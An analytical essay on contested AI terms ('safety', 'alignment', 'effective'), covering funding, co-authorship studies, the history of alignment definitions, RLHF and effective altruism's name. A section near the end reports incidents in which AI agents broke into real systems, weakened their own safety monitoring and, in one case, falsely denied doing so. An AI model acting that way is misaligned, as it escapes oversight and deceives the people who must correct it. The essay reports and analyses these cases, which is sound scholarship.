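- Redwood Research, which investigated the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient, according to Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*.
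- FAR.AI secured more than $30 million in commitments during 2025. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists Coefficient among the main supporters, along with Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a Georgetown think tank and a fund that AI companies support through their industry association.

Coefficient appears in all three. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which exists to reduce the risk of global catastrophes, gave 86% of its 2025 funding to AI, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*. A new research group that wants to work on "AI safety" full time will probably have to apply to one of a few donors, and at least two of the biggest started funding AI work because they feared a catastrophe.

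Much more money may be coming. Anthropic went public in November 2026 at a record valuation of $1.5 trillion, and its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the initial public offering (IPO) price. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that the company also plans to put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund. Many of its founders and staff have close ties to effective altruism, according to AFP's *From Carnegie to Claude* (2026). Their priorities are still unclear, and global health and animal welfare charities hope for a share. But if only 1% of the founders' pledge went to AI safety, the field would receive over $1.1 billion, about twice what Open Philanthropy had spent on the risks of advanced AI since 2016 by Justen's count. AI safety research would then depend heavily on fortunes from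 a company whose models it is supposed to judge.

As far as the public record shows, private donors have given AI ethics nothing on this scale. The Ford Foundation's $1.33 million award to the Algorithmic Justice League in 2023 was about a seventeenth of Coefficient's latest grant to Epoch. Comparing two grants proves little, though, and universities pay many ethics researchers' salaries, which don't appear in lists of donations. Manifund's bulletin also counts only the grants its compilers consider to be for AI safety, so if they left out a donor who pays for audits of hiring software, the figures would make the field look more concentrated than it is.

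### Who writes papers with whom

Roytburg and Miller's co-authorship study seems to offer harder evidence. Its best-known finding, that 83.1% of collaborations stay within safety or within ethics, suggests two largely separate camps, though that reading depends on how the figure was calculated.

The study uses 114 keywords for safety and 102 for ethics, compiled from surveys of the two fields. A paper counts as pure safety or pure ethics if all its matches come from one list, and as mixed if they come from both. Authors are classified the same way, based on all their papers together. The lists are broad. "Explainability", "testing" and "human feedback" count as safety, while "AI regulation", "deepfakes" and "copyright" count as ethics, so someone who studies how to test hiring tools for racial bias could easily match both. By this standard, 51% of the authors with at least two papers are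 mixed.

Roytburg and Miller describe the 83.1% as collaborations between people "exclusively focused on either safety or ethics", but that can't be right under their own rules. Two people who write a paper together share its keywords, so neither co-author of a pure safety paper can be a pure ethics author, and neither co-author of a mixed paper can be a pure author of any kind. A pure safety author and a pure ethics author therefore can never have written a paper together, and a count that left out the mixed authors would come to 100%.

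The paper's other percentages suggest that it put mixed authors into one camp or the other, perhaps according to which list they matched more often. It reports that 73.5% of safety researchers' collaborations are with other safety researchers, and that 68.2% of ethics researchers' are with other ethics researchers. For every 100 collaborations across the divide, this implies about 277 within safety (73.5 divided by 26.5, times 100) and about 214 within ethics. That puts 491 of 591 collaborations, or 83.1%, within one camp or the other. The numbers would hardly fit so well if there were a third group, and the same calculation works for the paper's other figures of this kind. Two people who each work on both subjects could therefore count as a collaboration within safety.

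In these collaborations, safety researchers fill about 55% of the places and ethics researchers 45%. If they chose partners at random, about 51% of pairs (0.55² + 0.45²) would be from the same side. The observed 83.1% is still far higher, roughly two thirds of the way from random pairing to complete separation.

Some of that gap comes from the method. Suppose two researchers each have two papers, one of which they wrote together. If the joint paper is about jailbreaking, it pushes both researchers towards the safety label, whatever else they work on. Co-authors therefore tend to get the same label even if neither cares which field the other belongs to. Roytburg and Miller checked their result against randomly shuffled labels, but shuffling removes this effect from the comparison and leaves it in the real figure. How much of the gap this effect explains is unknown.

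The paper's claim that the link between the fields is fragile is weaker still. According to the abstract, 5% of papers account for more than 85% of the connections, but the underlying results concern authors. The 5% of authors with the most connections lie on 88.1% of the shortest co-author chains between a safety researcher and an ethics researcher. When the safety and ethics labels are shuffled, the figure is still 86.4%. So nearly all of this concentration comes from a few AI researchers having a great many co-authors, not from any quarrel over safety and ethics.

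A less noticed result from the same study is that people in AI ethics are, by one measure of co-authorship, slightly further from each other than from people in AI safety. A chain of at most five co-authorship links connects 16.9% of pairs made up of one safety researcher and one ethics researcher, fewer than the 21.5% expected by chance. The figure is 15.0% for pairs of ethics researchers and 23.6% for pairs of safety researchers. By this measure, people in AI ethics look more like several small groups than one of two opposing camps.

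Even a perfect measure of the separation between two fields wouldn't show whether one controls the other. The study also provides little evidence about the community that critics accuse. Only one of its eight groups of safety keywords concerns catastrophe, and the others include robustness, honesty and prompt injection (hiding instructions in text that a model reads). The study may also have missed many of the people most worried about extinction, because it excluded preprints, which make up much of their published work. Roytburg and Miller had sensible reasons for this exclusion, since preprints haven't been through peer review and often duplicate conference papers.

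### Papers that ignore the other field

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh come closer to the dispute over the word by examining how safety and ethics papers discuss each other's field. They classified 95.4% of the papers they studied as "disengagement". In their discussion, they define this as a "deliberate refusal to engage" with the tensions between safety and ethics, but in their measurements they put a paper in the category if it scored below 3 out of 4 both for engaging with the other field and for combining the two.

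A paper that cites the other field in passing gets a low score even when no refusal was involved. The 95.4% is therefore at best an upper limit on deliberate refusal, and the real figure could be tiny.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna scored the papers, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also scored 272 of them. Their agreement with the model, measured by Cohen's kappa (where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), was initially 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. It reached 0.68 and 0.62 only after they had read the model's reasons, so the higher figures partly reflect how persuasive those reasons were. A second pair of markers who hadn't seen the reasons would have been a better check. Still, errors of this size would be unlikely to reverse the finding that the papers mostly ignore each other.

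Open hostility between the fields is rare, with only 32 papers rejecting the other field's whole framing of the problem. Of these, 26 are from ethics (1.48% of that field's papers) and 6 are from safety (0.34%). The ethics papers argue, for example, that fears of losing control depend on abilities that real systems often lack, or that talk of future threats hides harm already done.

The study found only six papers from the safety field attacking neighbouring fields, fewer than one might expect if the field were policing its boundaries. But the low count can't be evidence for either capture or peaceful specialisation. It fits both equally well, because a community that controls a word has no need to argue about it. People may also police the field's boundaries outside the material this study covered, which excluded social media and forums such as LessWrong and had no data on hiring decisions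 or rejected grants.

The fields meet on one subject, value alignment. About 31% of the papers that engage closely with the other field, whether to build on it or to attack it, deal with moral reasoning, compared with 10% of the disengaged ones. Papers that build on the other field might take a technique from safety, such as training a model on people's ratings of its answers, and discuss whose ratings it should use. Those that attack it express doubt that anyone can combine people's conflicting values into a single target. By contrast, none of the 59 papers that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh classed as bridging the two fields was about making models robust, compared with a fifth of the disengaged papers.

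Kasirzadeh also works at Google DeepMind and has a grant from Schmidt Sciences, which supports FAR.AI too. It would be hard to find an expert on this divide with no connection to either side.

### Safety research on ordinary failures

The best evidence against the accusation is *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), an earlier review by the same two researchers, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh. They examined mostly peer-reviewed research on AI safety and found much practical work on failures of current systems. Much of that work was about models that break when someone tampers with their input, or whose decisions nobody can explain. They argued that treating safety as a matter of existential risk could drive away researchers who care about safety for other reasons, and mislead the public about what the field does.

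Their newer collection of papers supports the same conclusion. The 56 kinds of risk they found in safety research include jailbreaking, brittle models and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Researchers in both fields study how models fail when the data changes, though ethics researchers ask whether the failures fall unfairly on some groups. Researchers in both fields also want to explain a model's behaviour. An ethics researcher might want an explanation that a rejected job applicant can use, while a safety researcher might trace which parts of the network produced the decision.

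So work doesn't have to fit the catastrophic conception to be published as safety research. However, the review has two limitations. It covers mainly peer-reviewed work, where the existential-risk community is least represented. It also can't establish motives from topics, since someone may study jailbreaking in current models because they expect much more dangerous ones later. Even in a safety field full of ordinary topics, a small group of donors could be choosing among them for their bearing on extinction.

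### How far the evidence reaches

The accusation holds only if there was a legitimate broader or rival use of the word. None of these studies examines who used "AI safety" first, and the history of the phrase favours the existential-risk community. But the review shows that a rival use exists and that many researchers work under it, so this condition is met.

One community's use of "safety" seems to govern the forums, career services and prizes that the community set up itself, but not the conferences, judging by the range of papers they accept. Donors are the more interesting case because people outside the community need their money. Coefficient's main fund in this area is called "Navigating Transformative AI", yet applicants find it in a list of AI safety funders. That suggests the catastrophic meaning has some influence over who can make a living from "AI safety" outside the universities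 and companies. Proving this would require seeing the applications that donors turned down, and the reasons. Access to lawmakers is a separate question that counting papers can't answer.

This evidence can't separate the effect of the community's position from the usefulness of its ideas, though the collapse of FTX, Bankman-Fried's exchange, in November 2022 was an accidental test. It ended his foundation's grants almost overnight. Ahmed recalls asking colleagues why their study would matter if the whole community had dissolved a year later, but found that by 2024 it was "bigger than ever". If the field had depended on one donor's money, it should have shrunk. But Open Philanthropy kept funding it, and ChatGPT, released the same month FTX failed, made worries about AI look much less eccentric. The episode counts against the crude explanation that a single fortune gave the community control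 of the word, but doesn't rule out subtler ones.

The last condition, that others lose standing, has the least data. Roytburg and Miller counted slightly more pure ethics papers (2,959) than pure safety papers (2,874) at the twelve conferences, so ethics researchers are still getting published. They may have lost money, posts or influence that they would have had if "safety" had kept a broader meaning. Testing this would require a study that follows researchers over time and includes whether those who applied for "AI safety" grants to study bias received them.

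## Alignment: from controlling advanced AI to shaping chatbots

"Alignment" is the word in this debate that people worried about extinction can best claim to have brought into use. They took it up in the mid-2010s, when many AI researchers thought it silly to talk about a machine's goals at all. It has since become the everyday name for the training that makes a chatbot helpful and polite, and some of its first users complain that they have lost control of its meaning.

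### From Wiener to "friendly AI"

The worry that a machine will pursue the wrong goal is much older than the term "alignment". The mathematician Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, imagined a machine that learns to fight a push-button war. It would have to practise on war games, because fighting enough real wars to learn from would probably wipe out humanity first. If the rules for winning the game didn't match what the country wanted, the machine might win by those rules at the cost of the country's survival. Wiener also imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt because nobody knew to stop production six months earlier.

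In *Safety without alignment*, Kornai, Bukatin and Zombori (2023) find the basic assumption of alignment research in one sentence of Wiener's article. It warns people to be certain that "the purpose put into the machine" is one they "really desire". The warning applies to machines "with whose operation we cannot interfere effectively". This condition matters because a machine with the wrong purpose is only a nuisance if people can easily switch it off. Researchers now tend to call the problem of giving a machine the right purpose "alignment" and the problem of staying able to interfere with it "control".

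In the 2000s Eliezer Yudkowsky called the goal "friendly AI", meaning a superhuman machine whose actions would turn out well for people. A reader's comment quoted in Language Log's *Interpersonal and socio-cultural alignment* recalls that this confused people, because "friendly" had a different meaning in ordinary speech, and that Yudkowsky later switched to "aligned". Chatbot companies have since given "aligned" a meaning rather close to "friendly" in the ordinary sense. (Language Log also points out that the sociologists Randall Stokes and John Hewitt wrote about "aligning actions" in 1976, so AI researchers weren't the first to use the word in roughly this way.)

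In *AI alignment*, Yudkowsky (2015) defined the subject as how to develop advanced machine intelligences "such that running them produces good outcomes in the real world". The word is meant to suggest a rocket, which someone has to point in a particular direction. In a later version of the page, Yudkowsky credits the computer scientist Stuart Russell with the phrase "value alignment problem", for the narrower task of matching an AI's preferences to "(potentially idealized) human preferences". Idealized preferences are roughly what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly.

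Paul Christiano, who worked on language models at OpenAI, wanted a still narrower definition. He had called the problem "AI control" until 2017, when people at MIRI suggested "alignment". In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), he used "intent alignment" for an AI that is "trying to do what we want it to do". If an assistant buys you apples because it thinks you like them, but you prefer oranges, it is still aligned by this definition. It was trying to get you what you wanted, and better knowledge would make it more useful but not more aligned.

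This definition separates an AI's motives from its abilities. Christiano thinks the motives are the urgent part, because an AI that is trying to help will make mistakes but probably won't try to take over. Critics on the same forums replied that the definition leaves out problems they consider just as urgent, such as working out what people ought to want, or stopping persuasive machines from corrupting people's values. Christiano thought Yudkowsky's definition was terrible. If alignment is whatever produces good outcomes, almost any work might count, and people who disagree about what matters will argue about the word.

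Christiano has the better case, at least for anyone who wants to measure progress. But Christiano admits that the narrow definition has a problem too, because it isn't clear what "trying" means for a neural network. Some people now say "intent alignment" and "outcome alignment" to distinguish the two ideas. *Alignment as Aimability or as Goalcraft?* proposes "aimability" for making an AI do what someone intends, good or bad, and "goalcraft" for choosing goals that lead to the best outcomes. Neither term is widely used.

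### What should an AI be aligned with?

In 2020 the philosopher Iason Gabriel, of Google DeepMind, set out the possible targets of alignment in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*. These targets can require different responses even to an ordinary request. For example, a man who has lost most of his savings on football bets might ask an AI assistant for the fastest way to borrow £2,000 before tonight's match.

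| Target | The AI does | For the gambler, it might |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | what he literally asks | find the fastest lender, even one with ruinous interest rates |
| Intentions | what he means by asking | find a fast loan on the best terms available |
| Preferences | what his past choices show he prefers, or what he would want if he were rational and well informed | arrange the loan and suggest a bet, or advise against both |
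| Interests | what is best for him | try to talk him out of it |
| Values | what is morally right, as he or his society sees it | also consider the family who will share the debt |

An assistant that finds a borrower the fastest lender, as he asked, is aligned with his instructions but can be badly misaligned with his interests. More engineering would not settle whether "alignment" should refer to his instructions or his interests.

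Bristow and colleagues point out that disadvantaged people can learn to expect less than would be good for them, so an AI that follows their stated preferences may help to keep them disadvantaged. This is a risk even though preferences look like the most democratic target, since they leave the choice to the user. Bristow and colleagues also object to "misalignment" as a euphemism. If software wrongly costs someone a job or gives them a bad credit score, the word makes it sound as though two parts were slightly out of line.

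Kornai and colleagues think the chief problem with the approach is the lack of an agreed target. People disagree about morality within and between societies, and reconciling their ethical systems would take decades or centuries. Gabriel answers this kind of objection by arguing that it would be enough to find fair principles that people with different moral beliefs could all endorse on reflection, without first finding the true morality. Many political institutions work this way, though they also took centuries to develop.

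In *Safety without alignment*, Kornai and colleagues propose making AI safe without aligning it to human values. They rely on an argument by the philosopher Alan Gewirth that any rational being with purposes must, to avoid contradicting itself, respect other such beings' rights to freedom and well-being. On their view, AI systems would become more reliably moral as they became better at reasoning, whereas values imposed by people might fade. Other researchers have checked a formal version of Gewirth's argument with a theorem prover, a program that verifies each logical step. But a theorem prover can confirm only that a conclusion follows from its premises, and many philosophers reject Gewirth's premises. Even if the argument is sound, someone would still have to build a machine that acts on its conclusions. People often act against their better judgement, as Kornai and colleagues acknowledge.

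### How training on ratings changed the word

All this was theory for several years, until GPT-3, the 2020 language model from which OpenAI developed ChatGPT, made it practical. OpenAI had trained GPT-3 only to predict the next piece of text. *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*, by a founding research director of the UK's AI Security Institute, gives translation as an example. A user who wanted the French for "apple" could write a list that paired "strawberry" with "fraise" and "orange" with "orange", then write "apple" and leave a gap, and GPT-3 would probably fill it with "pomme". If the user asked for a translation instead, GPT-3 might continue with more questions of the same kind. GPT-3 could translate, but OpenAI had not trained it to respond to questions by answering them.

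The usual remedy is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), or training on human ratings. A typical version goes like this:

1. People write good answers to a range of requests, and the developer trains the model to imitate them.
2. The model produces several answers to each new request, and paid raters rank them by following the company's guidelines.
3. The developer trains a second model, called a reward model, to give each answer a score that predicts the raters' choices.
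4. The first model writes many more answers, the reward model scores them, and the training process adjusts the first model to make high-scoring answers more likely.
5. The developer collects ratings of the new answers and repeats the cycle.

The scores in step 3 usually come from a formula. If two answers have scores *a* and *b*, the reward model predicts that a rater will prefer the first with probability 1/(1 + e^−(*a*−*b*)). Equal scores give 50%, and a one-point lead gives about 73%. The formula doesn't include truth, kindness or safety, so they affect the result only if they affect which answer a rater picks.

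Raters can easily see whether an answer is polite, follows the request and avoids insults. They may miss an invented fact in a fluent paragraph, and they can't see what the model would do if it controlled a company's computers. Training therefore rewards the qualities that show up in a short answer, and can also reward flattery. When a developer calls the resulting model "aligned", the word probably means that the model is helpful, polite and willing to refuse what the guidelines forbid.

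These qualities make chatbots easier to sell. *What just happened?*, a critical history by someone who joined OpenAI in 2021, cites a result from InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained on human ratings. People preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) to those of a GPT-3 model more than a hundred times its size. The Gradient's *The Artificiality of Alignment* says that researchers who set out to prevent extinction seem to be solving the old problem of "building a product that people will pay for".

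ChatGPT often made up facts and then defended them. Christiano counted this as misalignment, and alignment techniques might help with it. But soon after ChatGPT's release, Christiano worried in *AI alignment is distinct from its near-term applications* that if companies used those techniques to build extremely cautious chatbots, frustrated users would come to think alignment meant "making AI systems inoffensive" and might then oppose the work that could prevent a catastrophe. One reader replied that the word had already "transmuted" into forcing AI to express the correct politics. Another pointed out that AI developers didn't share that reader's values, so the reader would not want an AI aligned with its developer at all.

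### Has the word lost its object?

*What does it mean for an AGI to be safe?*, an essay by a researcher close to Yudkowsky, prefers "alignment" to "safety" but had already warned that the word was "slowly sliding backwards on the semantic treadmill" and might need replacing. In a 2021 doctoral thesis, the former director at the AI Security Institute wrote that "alignment" was becoming more popular than "AI safety" and was more specific to existential risk. About five years later, the associations had reversed. According to *"Alignment" and "Safety", part one*, a researcher explained, "I just do alignment, not that crazy safety stuff".

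*What just happened?* makes the more serious charge that the distinction between alignment research and making AI more powerful has lost most of its meaning. One of its examples is WebGPT, an OpenAI project that let a language model search the internet. An OpenAI researcher justified the project as alignment work, arguing that a model that could look things up might be more honest, and several people who cared about alignment joined it. WebGPT was the direct forerunner of ChatGPT, whose success brought billions of dollars into the race to build more powerful AI.

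That history is persuasive about WebGPT, which had a weak claim to be called alignment, but less so about human ratings. Christiano has argued that ChatGPT would have had much the same effect if OpenAI had trained it only on examples of good conversations, which would mean the ratings contributed little. The InstructGPT result counts against this, but a preference for one model's answers doesn't show how many people would have signed up for the other.

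Another, simpler reply to the complaint that companies emptied the word "alignment" of meaning is that the early definitions also cover chatbots. GPT-3 could translate "apple" but often didn't when asked, and training on ratings made it do so. This clearly fits Christiano's definition of alignment, or at least looks from the outside as if it does. None of the early definitions mentions extinction. Yudkowsky's requires good outcomes, Russell's the right preferences and Christiano's the right intentions, all of which apply to far more than keeping everyone alive.

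In Haslanger's terms, though, the early users' operative concept was narrower than their manifest one. On their forums, alignment usually meant the problem of superhuman machines, and they would have been puzzled to hear the word applied to polite customer service. They did lose something when its meaning broadened, but this looks like dilution more than capture, because the companies mostly stretched the word and didn't stop anyone from using it in the old way. Insiders also did much of the stretching. Christiano and Dario Amodei, who both helped to develop training on human ratings at OpenAI, were trying to prevent a catastrophe.

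The looser meaning can blur a distinction that *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2* draws between getting a model to do what people want and getting it to *want* to do what they want. Ratings provide evidence mainly of the first. The essay calls finding out whether a model also wants to do what people want "the assurance problem", and suggests that this is probably harder than alignment itself. When a company says that its model is well aligned, it may mean only that the model has behaved well so far.

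### Aligned but unsafe, safe but unaligned

Kornai and colleagues asked ChatGPT for a short program to delete every file in one folder that also appears in a second folder. The program was correct and clearly explained. But if the user accidentally names the same folder twice, every file in it counts as a duplicate, and the program deletes them all. ChatGPT followed the instruction exactly and probably served the user's intention to remove duplicates, but it did not protect the user's interest in keeping at least one copy.

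The gap is wider when the user is malicious. An AI that helps a fraudster empty pensioners' bank accounts is intent-aligned, because it is trying to do what its operator wants, and the more capable it is, the more dangerous it becomes. It isn't aligned with society's values, but that is a different target on Gabriel's list, and a company that advertises an "aligned" model rarely says which target it means. The problem remains even when operators are honest. *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2* warns that AI systems could end up faithfully serving institutions that care about profit and not about people.

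A chatbot that refuses every request is safe, at least for people who don't depend on it, but it isn't aligned with anyone. *What does it mean for an AGI to be safe?* criticizes the word "safety" because it lets people declare success with a machine that does nothing useful. The essay calls a powerful AI safe if using it has at most a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. It argues that anyone who could get the risk of a truly useful system down to 50% would have solved most of the problem and could easily reduce the risk further. A safety engineer would never accept that threshold, and few members of the public would either.

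Engineers have a more general objection to treating the two words as one. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, argues that alignment is a system requirement and not a safety property. A system requirement states what a product has to do to satisfy the people it is for. Safety means preventing the product from harming its surroundings, including when it does exactly what its makers intended. Khlaaf gives this example from automated driving:

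- System requirement: the car moves into the correct lane for its next turn.
- Safety requirement: the car does not cross a lane boundary if this would make another road user, travelling at a legal speed, accelerate, brake or corner at more than two metres per second squared.

A car could do what its passenger wants every time and still force cyclists off the road. Engineers identify safety requirements by asking who could get hurt, which is a separate question from what the passenger wants. Khlaaf says that confusing the two has allowed AI developers to "abdicate safety" by presenting a system that meets its makers' intent as a safe one.

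Yudkowsky takes nearly the opposite view and complains that "AI safety" makes good behaviour sound like an optional extra. Nobody has a separate theory of "bridge safety", because making sure a bridge stays up is part of building it. That is a good argument against adding safety at the end, but it doesn't answer Khlaaf. Bridge builders still have to satisfy inspectors, who need to check more than what the designer intended.

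Khlaaf's distinction between alignment and safety is less clear than it looks, because safety also involves value judgments. Khlaaf calls alignment measures "subjective at best", but defines safety as preventing effects that are "undesirable or harmful", and somebody has to decide what is undesirable. Khlaaf is still right on the practical point that good intentions, whether the maker's or the machine's, don't replace a search for hazards.

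### Misaligned or over-persistent?

Some researchers have recently become much less worried about alignment. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso quit a job in AI safety, believing that current methods would be enough to keep AI under human control and that there was "no point" in more speculative work. David Dalrymple, of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, estimated the chance that AI causes human extinction at 5–8%, down from 40–50%. Several failures in 2026, including the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, tested that confidence.

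Anthropic examined four failures of its own in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). Its Claude models broke into real systems after testers told them they were in a simulation, when a misconfiguration had in fact connected them to the internet. The company called this behaviour misaligned.

Christiano's definition does not obviously support this verdict. The testers had asked for attacks and had said that nothing was real. A model that believed them was trying to do what they wanted and was wrong about the world, like the assistant who bought apples. Calling the models misaligned in this sense therefore commits Anthropic to a claim about how they handled evidence, not only about the damage they did. In the company's account, the models discounted signs that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. An assistant who cared what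 the testers wanted would have stopped to check, because no tester wants to attack a stranger by accident.

OpenAI was less definite about two cases involving its own agents. ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026) that the agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and that one then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI suggested this could be "benign" over-persistence, meaning roughly that the agents were too determined to finish their work, but it had no satisfying explanation.

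"Benign" is a claim about the agents' motive. If they only wanted to finish their tasks, we would expect them to leave the monitoring alone whenever it isn't in the way. The false denial is harder to explain by that motive, because lying about a finished task doesn't help to finish it, though a model could also give a false account of its actions without planning to deceive. Whatever the agents' motive, weakened monitoring is a hazard in Khlaaf's sense, a condition that can lead to harm.

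The choice between "misaligned" and "over-persistent" therefore depends partly on the facts and partly on the definition. By Yudkowsky's broad standard, both companies' agents were misaligned, because running them led to bad outcomes. We can reach this verdict without knowing why the agents acted as they did, but for the same reason it doesn't help an engineer decide what to fix. By the standard of the polite chatbot, over-persistence is closer to an excess of alignment, since the agents pushed hard to complete the work they had been given. Christiano's definition is the hardest to apply, because it requires showing what a system was trying to do, which behaviour alone rarely settles.

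### When the industry is what's misaligned

The word has also spread beyond the behaviour of machines. In the declaration *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (September 2026), Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, applied it to the AI industry. They accept that AI can now solve major mathematical problems, but say that AI companies harm mathematics by treating famous problems as a benchmark, because solving problems is only a proxy for the real goal, which is understanding.

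The signatories use "misalignment" for a mismatch between the goals of an industry and those of the field it has entered. The models in their complaint produced the proofs that companies asked for, so they were aligned by Christiano's definition. This use of the word is far from the fear of a rogue superintelligence but close to Wiener's example of the war machine, which won on points because its designers had chosen a score that didn't match what the country wanted. The mathematicians think AI companies have chosen such a score for mathematics, and that machines are now very good at raising it.

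Critics who describe AI companies' work on mathematics as a problem of alignment have to do more than object to the companies' publicity. They have to show that understanding is the goal of mathematics, or at least a goal that the companies ought to respect, and that the rush to solve famous problems damages it. A company could reply that a proof is worth having even if few people understand it yet, and that mathematicians are free to study it afterwards. An engineer who relies on a theorem might agree. The dispute raises a question that the AI ethics community has long asked about alignment, which is who gets to choose the target. When chatbots are trained on ratings, that choice is left to whoever writes the raters' guidelines.

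## Effective: a claim about results that became a badge and an accusation

People who argue about AI call things "effective" for producing very different results. The word ought to be easier to define than "aligned", because something is effective if it produces its intended result, and anyone who knows that result can check.

### Effective at what?

In American drug regulation, a manufacturer has to show that a medicine is both safe and effective. A sugar pill would meet the first requirement but not the second. The White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights borrowed both words for software. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022), developers should test their systems before release and monitor them afterwards to demonstrate that they are "safe and effective based on their intended use". If these measures reveal serious problems, not deploying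 the system should be a possible outcome.

The White House gave the example of a company that installed AI-powered cameras in its delivery vans to assess how safely its drivers drove. The cameras penalised drivers when other cars cut them off, so some drivers lost bonuses. The cameras failed to measure safe driving correctly, although they didn't cause any crashes. "Effective" in this sense means that a particular product works for a particular use, which a regulator can test.

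Effective altruists use a more demanding standard. William MacAskill, the Oxford philosopher who co-founded the movement, describes its goal in *The Definition of Effective Altruism* (2019) as doing the most good with a given amount of resources. By this standard, whether a project is effective depends on what else the same resources could have achieved. Suppose a charity spends $50,000 training one guide dog, and the dog does its job perfectly. A regulator would call the training effective, but an effective altruist would not if the same money could have paid for operations that stopped 500 people from going blind.

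Supporters of effective accelerationism (e/acc) took the word "effective" from effective altruism, the movement whose caution they opposed. The rest of their vocabulary is older. Fortune (2025) traces "techno-optimism" to the years just after the Second World War and "accelerationism" to science fiction, and notes that Marc Andreessen has embraced both, publishing a "techno-optimist manifesto" in 2023 and frequently tweeting "e/acc". Effective altruists can sometimes estimate how many lives a donation saves per dollar, but e/acc has no comparable measure of effectiveness. Its supporters mostly use the word to express their belief that speed will do more good than caution, which is the point in dispute.

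### A name for a legal entity

Effective altruism was named rather casually, according to MacAskill's *The history of the term ‘effective altruism’* (2014). In 2011 two young organisations in Oxford wanted to register a joint charity so that they could pay staff. They were Giving What We Can, which encourages people to pledge part of their income to charity, and 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice. They also needed a word for people like themselves. The usual one was the joking "super-hardcore do-gooder", and MacAskill complained in an email that the current term, "do-gooder", "sucks".

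The organisers asked people to combine adjectives from one list, such as "hardcore", "rational", "optimal", "evidence-based" and "effective", with nouns from another, which ranged from "altruist" and "utilitarian" to the invented "benetarian". This produced a shortlist of 15 names, including the Effective Utilitarian Community, the Alliance for Rational Compassion and the Big Visions Network. MacAskill lists 17 people who voted in December, when the Centre for Effective Altruism won by a clear margin, though nobody had very strong views. MacAskill had argued for "effective altruism" but thought it too abstract to catch on. The founders didn't intend the Centre to have any public presence.

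Outside Oxford the name was still unsettled the following March, when Kaufman (2012), in *A Name for a Movement?*, listed rivals such as "optimal philanthropy" and "efficient charity" and leaned towards "smart giving" or "effective giving". Within a year the community seemed to have settled on "effective altruism". MacAskill thinks a 2013 TED talk by the philosopher Peter Singer established the name. Readers of MacAskill's history found earlier uses, one by Eliezer Yudkowsky in 2007 and one from January 2003 on the wiki of SL4, a mailing list about superhuman AI. So people worried about AI had used the phrase before the Oxford group adopted it, but it apparently hadn't spread.

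### An aim or a boast?

The voters could have chosen "rational" or "evidence-based", which describe a method, but they chose "effective", which describes a result. Critics object to this choice. A group can truthfully call itself evidence-based as soon as it uses evidence, but it is effective only if its efforts work. Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation* complains that the labels "effective altruism" and "effective accelerationism" let anyone who adopts them pose as a deep-thinking do-gooder, since nobody wants to be ineffective. An admirer of the name, who worked at an oil plant and regarded the job as a way of helping others, saw this as its great advantage. Commenting under MacAskill's history, the admirer wrote that people stop objecting when they hear the word, because "How can you argue with effectiveness?"

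In Stevenson's terms, the critics are describing a persuasive definition. "Effective" used to mean that something did its job. It now means that nothing else would have done more good for the money, but it is still praise. Under the new meaning, the guide-dog trainers are "ineffective" even though nobody has criticized how they train dogs. City officials in Zurich seem to have felt a similar implication during a ballot initiative, when they asked an effective altruist, unprompted, why they were supposed to be ineffective.

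The usual reply is that the name describes an aim, not an achievement, just as a cancer institute doesn't claim to have cured cancer. The Centre for Effective Altruism defines effective altruism as a philosophy that encourages people "to find the most effective ways to help others". Someone who follows it and looks for the best charity can still fail by the movement's own standard if they pick a useless one.

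This is a good defence of the philosophy's name. It is a weaker defence of "effective altruist", the founders' term for a kind of person, because that sounds like "effective surgeon", someone whose patients get better. The defence also works better for some causes than for others. Researchers can give nets to randomly chosen villages and count the cases of malaria. No such trial is possible for human extinction, so a donor who calls a grant for AI risk "effective" is relying on a judgement about probabilities. People may give that judgement some of the credibility of the malaria trials because the same word is used for both.

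Scharpf (2026), in *How Silicon Valley uses 'effective altruism' for moral laundering*, argues that even that credibility belongs to someone else. Scharpf, an economist who founded a social enterprise, points out that Michael Kremer, Esther Duflo and Abhijit Banerjee pioneered randomised trials of anti-poverty programmes years before the movement existed, and won a Nobel prize for it in 2019. Early evaluators in effective altruism relied heavily on these results and, in Scharpf's view, repackaged them for technology donors. Scharpf is right about who came first, but this is weak evidence that the movement captured the word "effective". Development economists still decide among themselves what counts as a good trial, and it would be hard to argue that they lost standing when rich people began to fund the programmes that did well in their trials.

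### A label that people stopped wanting

Scharpf's more serious complaint is that people have used the movement's name to excuse reckless ways of getting rich. Sam Bankman-Fried had promoted effective altruism and its idea of "earning to give", which means making a lot of money to donate it. He then turned out to have run an $8 billion fraud at the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. In November 2026 Netflix released a drama about the fraud, called *The Altruists*, on the day Anthropic's shares began trading.

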